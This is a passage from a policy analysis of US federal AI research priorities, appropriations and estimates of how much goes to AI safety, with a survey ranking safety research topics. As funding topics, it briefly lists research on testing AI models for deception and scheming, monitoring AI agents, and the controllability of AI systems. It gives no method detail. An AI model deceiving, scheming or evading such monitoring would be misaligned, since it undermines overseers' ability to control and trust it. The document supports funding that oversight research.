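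The second section, on evaluation, includes guidelines to help agencies test the AI they use, research on how to measure AI models, and at least two meetings a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. The Department of Energy and NSF were to invest in testbeds, which are secure settings where researchers can try out AI systems under realistic conditions. NIST was to bring companies and researchers together to develop new measurement methods. The White House also suggested that regulators could eventually use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which would make this research part of AI oversight.

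Much of this could have come from the 2023 plan, but the reasons had changed. The Biden administration wanted to protect people's rights and safety, while the Trump administration wanted to use AI in defence and other work "where lives are at stake" and saw unpredictable behaviour as an obstacle. The difference may hardly matter to a researcher studying why a model gives wrong answers, since the same experiment serves both purposes.

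On social harm, the Action Plan includes research on AI's effects on jobs and wages but has nothing comparable to the 2023 plan's chapter on ethics. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's framework for managing AI risks. A military argument for interpretability supports work on systems the armed forces want to buy, but it is a weaker reason to study harms to consumers.

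The Action Plan twice refers to the new strategic plan as "forthcoming". A year later, in July 2026, the research budget guidance from Kratsios and Vought cited the Department of Energy's fusion roadmap and a general science report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, but no strategic plan for AI research. If OSTP has not published a replacement, it has missed the May 2026 deadline, and the 2023 plan, which the administration has disowned, is still the latest edition.

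### The priorities memos

The yearly priorities memos matter more to an agency's budget office than the strategic plan does. They are also much shorter, so they have room for fewer topics.

In August 2023 the Biden administration's memo for FY 2025 called for "trustworthy" AI that protects people's rights and safety, repeating language from the strategic plan released three months earlier. But the full-year continuing resolution for FY 2025 left little room for new priorities.

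In its September 2025 memo for FY 2027, the White House dropped the word "trustworthy" and named technical subjects. The memo lists "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among the areas of emphasis in fundamental AI research. Controllability is roughly people's ability to stop or correct a system, and steerability their ability to direct what it does. The memo also lists adversarial robustness, resilience, security, and better methods for evaluating AI. It includes these subjects alongside new AI designs and more efficient training, and does not indicate how an agency should choose between them.

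The FY 2027 memo is in some ways the more useful of the two for safety researchers. "Trustworthy" can cover anything from privacy to robot reliability, so an agency can relabel existing projects to fit it more easily than it can present an unrelated project as interpretability research.

Those subjects do not appear in the FY 2028 memo, issued ten months later. In it, Kratsios and Vought name a single national mission for AI, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by an executive order of 24 November 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The mission's goal is to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Agencies are to treat it as "a central R&D priority". The memo's AI priorities are new scientific uses of AI, models trained for particular sciences, better scientific data, and laboratories that AI can help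 run.

The 14-page memo has no item on AI safety, interpretability, control of AI systems or the evaluation of AI models. Its second half covers how agencies should fund research, train scientists and work with industry. When Kratsios and Vought write about risk, they mean the chance that a project will fail or lose money.

| Document | Explaining and controlling AI | Security and robustness | Testing and standards | Ethical and social effects |
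|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plans, 2016 and 2019 | Explainability and long-term safety | Part of Strategy 4 | Strategy 6 | Strategy 3 |
| Strategic plan, 2023 | Explainability, under ethics in the summary | Part of Strategy 4 | Strategy 6, with auditing added | Strategy 3, broadened |
| Request for comments, April 2025 | None | One shared example, plus a mention of robustness | The same shared example | Education and workers only |
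| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | DARPA-led programme | The same programme, plus a hackathon | A section of its own | Effects on jobs and wages |
| FY 2027 memo | Interpretability, controllability and steerability | Adversarial robustness, resilience and security | Evaluation methods | None among the AI priorities |
| FY 2028 memo | None | None for AI systems | None for AI systems | None |

The omission does not show that the administration opposes safety research. The Action Plan is only a year older than the memo, and Kratsios and Vought's general reason for leaving subjects out is that the government should not crowd into AI research "where private capital is already abundant". They may include safety in that category, since the largest AI companies have safety teams. The memo is also mainly about science as a whole, so it gives little space to AI research that does not serve other sciences.

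Still, the memo encourages work that raises safety questions of its own. It describes laboratories in which AI systems propose hypotheses, carry out experiments, interpret the results and try again in real time. It names biotechnology as one of the fields for the Genesis Mission. The previous memo had a paragraph on biosafety and biosecurity, which included research on screening biological products for dangerous ones, but the FY 2028 memo has no equivalent.

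### Openings in the FY 2028 memo

An agency wanting to fund AI safety research in FY 2028 could still find support in the memo's general rules. Kratsios and Vought ask for more foundational research, meaning work whose benefits are distant, widely shared and hard for companies to turn into profit. They also want agencies to prefer AI projects that industry would probably not undertake alone, including projects whose results competing firms could all use. A published test for dangerous AI behaviour fits both descriptions. But the second rule appears under the heading of AI for scientific discovery, and OMB could fairly object that a test of chatbots has little to do with that.

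Some theoretical work on AI reliability would also qualify under the memo's priorities in mathematics and computer science, which include statistics, the foundations of data science, and uncertainty quantification (the study of how far to trust a computed result). The list does not include machine learning itself, and experiments on large language models would be hard to fit under it.

The memo's "gap maps" might be its most useful provision for safety researchers. Agencies are to compare the projects they fund with the unsolved problems in their fields and direct money to important problems that others neglect. An accurate map of AI research would probably include several safety problems. But each agency decides where its field ends, so one that sees AI as a tool for chemistry will map the gaps in chemistry rather than those in AI research.

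However, the cost-sharing rules could exclude the safety projects with the best claim to a grant, which are those that no company will pay for. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favour projects in which companies, charities, states or foreign partners pay a meaningful part of the cost. They also want prizes to attract at least $3 of private money for each federal dollar.

The earlier example of a safety test shows how much this depends on the case. Suppose the government offered a prize for the $25 million test, and private money had to cover three quarters of the cost, or $18.75 million. The five developers would gain $20 million in total, so the test would now be worthwhile if they all paid, with each contributing $3.75 million for a benefit of $4 million. But a developer that let the other four pay would get the same $4 million benefit for nothing, so the arrangement could easily collapse.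 If the developers did pay, they would be helping to fund a test of their own models, which is an awkward basis for oversight. Charities could pay instead, as they have no product to protect.

### A new name and a new risk report

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios had until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise finds that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

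The order changes no research priority, but it will make the priorities harder to trace. A search for "artificial intelligence" will find grants from before the order but miss new ones that use the new term, "superintelligence." The new term is also ambiguous. AI researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people, and many of them study the risks of such systems in particular, but federal documents can now also use it for ordinary AI such as spam filters.

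Agencies can adopt a name quickly. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carries a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. The page lists NIST's work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and help with applying good practice. Apart from the name, nothing in that list would surprise a reader of the 2023 strategic plan.

Two weeks later the White House returned to the subject of risk. Its AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas the advisers are to assess:

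- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

The second of these covers biological risks, which the July memo had dropped, and the third brings back another subject the memo had left out. There was no sign of the finished report by early December 2026.

The task force's schedule fits poorly with the FY 2028 budget. Gold reports that the task force has 120 days. If they run from its first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, which is 11 days after the President's budget is due. The budget may well be late, and OMB can change a request until it goes to Congress, so the advisers could still influence it. But by then agencies will have written their requests under a memo with no AI safety priorities, and a new item would have to replace something OMB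 had already approved. If the advisers' findings miss the FY 2028 request, they would have to wait for the FY 2029 one, unless agencies acted on them with money they already had.

### What a plan without a budget can bind

The 2023 plan includes a page on how to evaluate whether agencies are carrying it out, but such an evaluation has little effect because the plan sets no amounts to compare with what agencies spent. A priorities memo has more practical effect because OMB can cut a budget request that ignores it. OMB can also stop a project by refusing to forward the proposal to Congress, but it cannot make Congress fund one.

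Plans have the most effect on actions that cost little. NIST can use its existing staff to edit its risk framework, publish guidelines or hold two meetings a year. The White House can also use a plan to change how agencies distribute money that Congress has already provided. The Action Plan, for example, tells OMB to have agencies consider a state's AI regulations when they award AI-related funds, and to limit awards where those regulations might make the funding less effective. This instruction needs no new appropriation, although agencies must still follow the laws that created each programme.

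Rapid changes in White House plans make expensive priorities harder to carry out. In September 2025, the White House made interpretability a priority for FY 2027. Kratsios and Vought issued the next memo in July 2026, ten weeks before FY 2027 began, and it didn't include interpretability. A new programme takes about two years to go from a memo to its first awards, so an agency that started one in response to the FY 2027 memo would have to defend it through at least one budget round in which the White House no longer listed the subject. Agency heads know this, so they have a reason to fit a new priority into existing programmes instead of creating a new one for it.

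A plan can still help officials who already want to fund the work. An NSF programme director who proposes a call on interpretability can cite the Action Plan, which names NSF as a partner in that research. That makes it harder for a political appointee to reject the call as a leftover from the previous administration. Citing the 2023 plan no longer gives that protection, however good its chapters on safety and measurement are.

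The most useful items for this purpose name an agency and a definite task. The title of the fourth strategy, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", assigns no task to a particular agency, so no agency can be judged to have failed at it. The Action Plan's item on interpretability names DARPA as the leader, CAISI and NSF as partners, and three technical subjects. It has no budget or deadline, but DARPA routinely runs programmes of this kind and can pay for one from its existing research funds. The item on testbeds is easier for a budget office to put off, because testbeds are expensive to build and run and the item names two agencies without putting either in charge.

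## Spending targets, appropriations and the share that reaches safety

None of the White House plans or memos sets a total for AI research spending. The best-known figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, which recommended in 2021 that the government spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. A group of senators adopted the figure in 2024. Federal spending was then about $3 billion, including defence. Safety research probably received between 2% and 9% of that, according to the estimate below.

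### The $32 billion target

The commission estimated that agencies had spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in FY 2020. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the commission proposed doubling this amount every year for five years, which would increase it 32-fold.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a technology and national security think tank, notes that $32 billion is about what the government spends on biomedical research. This suggests that the country could afford that much, but not that AI researchers could use it well. SCSP calls the target a spending goal, not an end in itself.

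Spending never followed the commission's path. The table places the commission's first doubling in FY 2022, an assumption based on its having reported partway through FY 2021. The spending figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). The last column excludes DARPA, the military services and other Defense Department offices.

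| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal AI research, all agencies | Federal AI research without the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (requested) | $2.6 billion (requested) |

In FY 2024, non-defence spending was 28% of what the commission's path required, and it had fallen from the year before. Science budgets rarely grow nearly as fast as the commission wanted. According to National Science Foundation records, the agency's appropriation rose by a total of 43% between FY 2008 and FY 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

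Annual doubling would also have strained the supply of researchers. A doctorate takes about five years, so most of the researchers available to spend $32 billion in FY 2026 would already have had to be working or training in the field when the commission reported. The problem would have been worse for AI safety, which had far fewer researchers.

### The Senate roadmap

On 15 May 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led the group, which included Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They wanted Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year. Schumer expected to seek about the same amount again for defence.

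Legal limits on total spending were an obstacle, so the senators proposed to cover the difference with emergency appropriations, which do not count against those limits. Schumer had helped secure emergency money for the semiconductor industry in 2022 and hoped to do so again.

Much of the $32 billion would not have paid for AI research in the ordinary sense. Ambrose's list of priority programmes includes NSF's education work, microelectronics at the Department of Energy, regional technology hubs, and years of overdue building work at NIST. The AI items included computing time for researchers, the national AI research institutes, better data for science, and "grand challenge" programmes to transform fields such as medicine. The senators also wanted NIST and the Department of Energy to share a test bed, but it would have used AI to find new materials rather than tested AI systems.

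None of these items came with an amount for testing or safety. The list did cover NIST's AI programmes, which include testing. The senators separately recommended money to reduce the threat from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons made with the help of AI, partly through testbeds and model evaluation tools at the Department of Energy. But Congress could have met the $32 billion target and spent almost nothing on testing or safety.

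The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories, welcomed the roadmap's attention to research but had modest expectations. CRA's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* explained that the roadmap was a set of recommendations, not a bill, and that Senate committees would have to work out the details. CRA also warned that the roadmap could become obsolete if party control of the Senate changed.

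Republicans won control of the Senate that November. NSF would have been one of the main recipients of the emergency money, but none appears in its budget records through FY 2026. Its appropriation fell from $9.06 billion in FY 2024 to $8.83 billion in FY 2025 and $8.75 billion in FY 2026.

The FY 2025 figure also shows a weakness in the senators' method. Congress had labelled $234 million for NSF's research facilities as emergency funding that year, but President Trump decided that the need was not an emergency and cancelled the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. A president who disliked a $29 billion AI package could have cancelled it in the same way.

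Emergency money also suits some kinds of research better than others. In FY 2009 an economic stimulus law gave NSF $3.0 billion on top of its regular $6.5 billion, and a year later its budget fell back to $6.9 billion. A university can spend a one-time sum on equipment, but the money would be less useful to a testing body, which has permanent staff to pay.

### The CHIPS and Science Act gap

The senators also wanted Congress to fully fund the science programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that authorized large funding increases for NSF and other agencies. The table compares the amounts the Act authorized for NSF with what presidents requested and what Congress provided.

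| Fiscal year | Authorized | President's request | Appropriated | Appropriated as a share of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.90 billion | $10.49 billion | $9.88 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.65 billion | $11.35 billion | $9.06 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.71 billion | $10.18 billion | $8.83 billion | 53% |
| 2026 | $17.83 billion | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

Over the four years, Congress appropriated $36.5 billion of the $62.1 billion it had authorized, a shortfall of $25.6 billion. NSF's budget was largest in FY 2023, when Congress added about $1.0 billion in a supplementary law, and it has fallen every year since.

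Both the White House and Congress contributed to the gap. President Biden requested 73% of the authorized amount for FY 2024 and 61% for FY 2025, and Congress provided less than he requested. For FY 2026, Congress instead gave NSF more than twice what President Trump had requested.

Full funding would not have guaranteed any money for AI safety. The Act's schedule of amounts for NSF has no line for AI, and 72% of the sum authorized for research in FY 2026 is "unspecified", so NSF would have chosen which subjects to fund. The extra money would have helped indirectly, because NSF could have accepted more proposals in every field, including AI safety.

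The Act was more specific about NSF's newest division, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which turns research into products and works with companies. Congress authorized $3.55 billion for it in FY 2025, but NSF planned to spend $618 million. For FY 2027, Congress authorized $4.10 billion, and the budget request is $350 million. SCSP found that the Department of Energy's main programme for advanced scientific computing also received less than the Act had authorized.

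### The unsettled budget for FY 2027

Congress has not yet decided how much NSF will receive for FY 2027, and the proposals differ widely. The House figure in the table comes from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Senate figure comes from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes cuts to research.

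| Proposal for FY 2027 | NSF's budget | Change from FY 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request, April 2026 | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House committee bill, May 2026 | $7.00 billion | −20% |
| Senate committee bill, November 2026 | about $8.83 billion | +1% |

The House bill would cut NSF funding for research and science education by a combined 21%. It provides $6.4 billion for NSF's main research account, which would also have to cover science education. In FY 2026, the research account had $7.2 billion and science education had a separate $938 million. Comparing the research account alone shows a 10% cut, but this understates the reduction because it leaves out the added cost of science education.

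The final amount may well be closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's. For FY 2026, the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion and Congress settled on $8.75 billion, about 3% less. The same reduction this time would give NSF $8.6 billion. One previous year is weak evidence, though, and the House proposal is $1.8 billion lower than the Senate's.

Under the President's request, NSF would cut AI by a smaller percentage than most subjects. It would spend $655 million on AI, 32% less than the $965 million it planned for FY 2025. Because NSF's whole budget would fall by 55%, AI's share of it would rise from 11% to 17%. AI safety researchers applying to NSF would therefore find much less AI funding available, even though the agency gave AI a higher priority.

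The two committees want NSF to fund AI research mainly so that the US can compete. In the House report, members direct NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI. They also encourage it to support work on AI's implications for society, but COSSA mentions no sum for this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* introduces AI research at NSF and NIST as a way to make the US more competitive.

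NSF and NIST are running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, the House Appropriations Committee released a replacement that would last until 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The measure includes full-year funding for two of the twelve regular appropriations bills, one covering Congress and the other covering military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). Neither bill funds NSF or NIST.

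The House passed the replacement by 9 December. Heckman (2026), in *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown*, reports that the Senate postponed a procedural vote on its own version planned for that day. If the Senate accepts the March date and Congress takes until then to set agency budgets, NSF and NIST will be almost halfway through the fiscal year before they know theirs.

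### Pledges and money held back

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, more than its entire FY 2027 request for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The pledge gave the Genesis Mission its first defined budget but did not add to federal research funding. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. NSF has announced a $400 million investment over four years to support the same mission.

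Kovac does not say how many years the $5 billion covers. If it were for a single year, it would exceed the total that federal agencies spent on AI research in FY 2024. More likely, it covers several years or includes projects that agencies would have funded anyway. The money is for using AI in other sciences, so a project studying whether an AI system is safe would qualify only if that system were a scientific tool.

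Agencies may also fail to spend what Congress gives them. At a hearing that month, members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, or about 11% of NSF's FY 2026 budget. Kratsios was not aware of the details, but thought that NSF should be "more deliberative" about what it funds. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, senators have responded in their FY 2027 bills with stricter rules on reporting and on releasing calls for proposals promptly.

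### How the government counts AI research

The figure of about $3 billion comes from NITRD, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. NITRD has published a yearly total for AI since the FY 2020 budget request, after an executive order required agencies to count their AI research in a standard way. Each agency sorts its computing research into twelve categories, such as AI, robotics, cybersecurity, and data management.

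NITRD then adds two amounts. The first, "Core AI," covers research mainly about AI, such as a project on machine learning methods, and came to $1,789 million in FY 2024. The second, the "AI crosscut," came to $1,189 million and covers research in the other eleven categories that involves AI but has a different main subject. For example, a project on robots that use machine learning falls in the crosscut, under robotics.

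Safety has no line in the accounts because they group spending by technology rather than purpose. Research on flaws in an AI system's goals that an attacker could exploit counts as core AI. Human interaction covers general work on how people and machines interact, which might include how well a person can supervise an AI system. Much security research goes under cybersecurity. To total safety spending, an analyst would have to read the descriptions of thousands of projects.

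NITRD says its count is aligned with the strategies in the 2019 national AI research plan, one of which was the safety and security of AI systems, but its tables divide the money only by agency and technical category. If NITRD published a total for each strategy, the public would know roughly how much went to safety and security.

The breakdown by agency does show how much of the total has little to do with the safety of AI itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, accounted for 36% of the FY 2024 figure. Most of their share was in the crosscut, and the largest part of that was for managing and analysing medical data. The Defense Department accounted for 24%, NSF for 20% and NIST for less than 2%.

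| Agency | AI research in FY 2024 | Share of the federal total |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,060 million | 36% |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | $715 million | 24% |
| NSF | $603 million | 20% |
| Department of Energy | $211 million | 7% |
| NIST | $52 million | 2% |
| All others | $337 million | 11% |

NITRD describes the totals as "nondefense" spending, although they include DARPA and the military services. Comparing $3.0 billion with the commission's non-defence target therefore understates the gap. But the tables have no entry for the intelligence agencies' research arm, so they leave out some federal AI research.

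Agencies' own figures can also differ greatly from NITRD's. The National Science and Technology Council listed $691 million for AI in the National Science Foundation's (NSF) request for FY 2025. Congress then gave NSF $1.4 billion less than it had requested overall, yet NSF now reports that it planned to spend $965 million on AI that year, 40% more than the earlier figure. NSF may have moved money into AI or begun to count more projects as AI. It warned in its FY 2026 budget table that its AI amounts may overlap with other topics.

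The figures are also published late. The council published the supplement to the FY 2025 budget in November 2024, after FY 2025 had begun, and NITRD's tables end with that year's request. SCSP complained of a lack of "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" and partly blamed continuing resolutions, because they make it unclear how much money each programme has.

### Published estimates of safety's share

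Since nobody publishes spending figures for AI safety research, researchers have counted papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, used software to identify AI safety papers in a large collection of scientific publications and found that they made up about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave a range of 1% to 3% in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*.

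The shares that Strauss and colleagues found, about 12% for universities and 15% for companies, are much higher.

Most of the difference comes from what each group counted. The Georgetown researchers compared safety papers with all AI papers worldwide, including many that apply AI to medicine, farming or engineering. Strauss and colleagues looked only at papers on generative AI from leading universities and companies, where interest in safety is unusually strong. They also included reliability, which covers everyday errors as well as serious harm. The 2% figure is the better guide for a funder with a broad portfolio, and the 12% figure is better for a programme on the newest AI systems.

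Neither figure measures spending. A theoretical paper may cost little more than its writer's salary, while an experiment on a large model can require a lot of computing time. Safety's share of spending is lower than its share of papers if safety papers cost less than average to produce, and higher if they cost more.

### An estimate for federal spending

These shares can be combined with the agency totals to give a rough range for the US government. The calculation uses FY 2024, the latest year for which the council gives enacted amounts for each agency, and rests on the following assumptions:

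- Half of NIST's AI research is safety research in the low case and all of it in the high case, because testing and measurement are NIST's main work on AI.
- NSF, the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security spend 2% of their AI money on safety in the low case, the share in the Georgetown count. In the high case they spend 12%, the universities' share in the study by Strauss and colleagues.
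- NIH and the remaining agencies spend nothing on AI safety in the low case and 2% in the high case, because they mostly apply AI to other subjects.
- A share of papers is a fair substitute for a share of money.

| Agencies | AI research in FY 2024 | Low estimate for safety | High estimate for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | $52 million | $26 million | $52 million |
| NSF | $603 million | $12 million | $72 million |
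| Defense Department, including DARPA | $715 million | $14 million | $86 million |
| Energy and Homeland Security | $246 million | $5 million | $29 million |
| NIH and all others | $1,363 million | $0 | $27 million |
| Total | $2,978 million | $57 million | $266 million |
| Share of federal AI research | | 1.9% | 9.0% |

NIST accounts for almost half of the low result. If only a fifth of NIST's AI research counted as safety, that total would drop to $42 million, or 1.4%. NSF and the Defense Department together account for about 60% of the high result. An audit of those two agencies' AI grants and contracts would therefore narrow the range more than any other single piece of work.

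A stricter definition of safety would put the share near or below the bottom of the range. For example, counting only work on loss of human control over AI would exclude most of NIST's standards work and most defence research on reliability. A broader definition that covered fairness, privacy and the safety of medical AI would include a good part of NIH's spending and could raise the share above 9%.

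The council's list of large budget changes offers a partial check. For FY 2025 the Biden administration requested three increases with a clear link to testing or assurance:

- $43.5 million for a new AI initiative at NIST
- $30 million for computing facilities at the National Nuclear Security Administration, where staff would probe AI systems for dangerous abilities and weaknesses
- $16 million at Homeland Security for research that included AI security and assurance, along with software assurance and data privacy

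Together these came to $89.5 million, more than the whole low estimate for FY 2024 and equal to about a quarter of the net increase the administration wanted for all federal AI research. Some of the money was for other purposes, so the true fraction was lower, but still far above safety's probable share of existing spending.

Congress never voted on these increases individually. Under the full-year continuing resolution for FY 2025, agencies that wanted to go ahead with them generally had to take the money from something else. Several DARPA programmes were ending at the same time, including one on making AI robust against deception and one on assuring the behaviour of autonomous systems. The council attributed part of a $33 million fall in DARPA's core AI request to their completion.

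### The proposal to spend a third

Besides estimating safety's share, Bengio and colleagues proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, to bring this spending closer to what they spend on making AI more capable. The problems they list include overseeing systems that are hard for people to check, making AI robust, explaining its behaviour, and testing for dangerous abilities.

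For the US government in FY 2024, a third would have been $992 million, nearly four times the high estimate of what it spent and about 17 times the low estimate.

A fixed share is attractive mainly because it grows with the field. If a government doubles its AI research, spending on safety doubles too, without a separate decision that opponents could block. The public can also check a share easily once agencies agree on how to count safety spending. The choice of fraction is a judgement about priorities, though, and much the same arguments would support a quarter or a half.

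Critics can fairly object that the rule covers too much, since NIH should not have to divert a third of its spending on medical data to studies of whether chatbots deceive their users. If the rule covered only NIST, NSF, Energy, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, the target would be $538 million. Under the assumptions above, those agencies spent between 4% and 15% of their AI money on safety, so they would still have to more than double that share. Alternatively, NIH could count research on whether diagnostic tools work equally well for all patients. Bengio and colleagues' phrase "ethical use" would allow that, but then a funder could reach a third while spending very little on the severe risks in the article's title.

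The broad wording would also make it easy to relabel ordinary projects, as "trustworthy" did in the FY 2025 memo, and outsiders could not easily object as long as the government's accounts don't define safety. A fixed share also gives agencies a reason to cut other AI work. An agency with $72 million of safety research in a $603 million AI budget could reach a third by cutting the rest of its AI work to $144 million, without funding any more safety research.

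The field of AI safety could not supply enough good proposals at short notice to use $992 million a year in typical university grants. NSF's average research grant in FY 2025 was about $192,000 a year for three years. At that size, $992 million a year would support roughly 5,200 grants at once and require about 1,700 new ones each year, equal to 30% of all the research grants NSF made in FY 2025 across all subjects. Permanent testing staff and computing time for large experiments would use money faster than university grants do. A government could also raise the share in steps over several years while it trained more people.

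For safety research, the share matters as much as the total. Raising all federal AI spending to $32 billion would multiply it by almost eleven. If safety kept its present share, it would receive about $0.6 billion on the low estimate and $2.9 billion on the high one. Giving safety a third of the FY 2024 budget would have provided $1.0 billion without increasing the total.

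## How funders decide which safety research to support

A government that reserves money for AI safety still has to choose between topics. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 of them, from tests of whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon to the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Five criteria cover most of the reasons for preferring one topic to another:

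- Importance is how much harm the research would prevent if it succeeded.
- Tractability is how much progress a given sum of money would buy.
- Neglect is how little others, especially AI companies, would do without the funder's help.
- Usefulness to regulators is how far the results would help officials write rules, test AI systems or check what companies tell them.
- Capability risk is the chance that the results would help developers build more dangerous systems.

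Some important problems don't need more research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., July 2026) describes the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are that companies haven't agreed on standards or adopted the tools. Money for standards would probably help more than another grant for detection methods.

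Funders can estimate how neglected a topic is by counting the papers on it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black communities, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability accounted for 35%, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. About 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. A funder could conclude that a grant to study AI's users would add more than another grant for interpretability, but a topic can also have few papers because nobody has found a good way to study it.

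CNAS gave a lot of weight to whether research is useful to regulators. Two of its four tests for federal funding are about whether the research would inform policy or help officials carry it out. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim. Research that gave officials a way to verify those claims would score highly on usefulness to regulators even if it taught AI researchers little.

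### How weights change the ranking

Suppose a funder scores three topics from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The scores below are invented. In the last row, a high score means low capability risk, so a higher score is better in every row.

| Criterion | Tests for weapons knowledge | Forecasting new AI abilities | Chatbots' effects on distressed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tractability | 5 | 3 | 4 |
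| Neglect | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Usefulness to regulators | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Low capability risk | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose three funders agree on these scores but weight the criteria differently. One gives each criterion 20%. A testing agency gives 50% to usefulness to regulators, 20% each to importance and tractability, and 10% to capability risk. A science agency gives 50% to importance, 30% to neglect, and 10% each to tractability and usefulness to regulators.

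| Funder | Weapons tests | Forecasting | Distressed users | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | Distressed users |
| Testing agency | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | Weapons tests |
| Science agency | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 | Forecasting |

Each topic ranks first for one funder, although the funders agree about the facts. The science agency's choice also depends on giving capability risk no weight. If it moved 20 percentage points of weight from importance to capability risk, forecasting would fall from first place to last, with a score of 3.5.

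A topic's ranking also depends on how the funder combines the scores. A topic that scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability has the same average as one that scores 3 for both. If the funder multiplies the scores instead, the first topic gets 5 and the second gets 9. Multiplying makes sense for these two criteria, because research that can't succeed prevents no harm, however important its subject is. For capability risk, a funder might prefer a cut-off. In the example, a minimum score of 2 would rule out forecasting under any set of weights.

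### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues carried out their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published on the listed topics, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the topics in them by agreeing or disagreeing, on a five-point scale, with two statements:

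- For importance, the statement was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The survey team calculated each topic's "promise" by multiplying its average ratings on the two questions, for a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top five, the bottom two and three in between.

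| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
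| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

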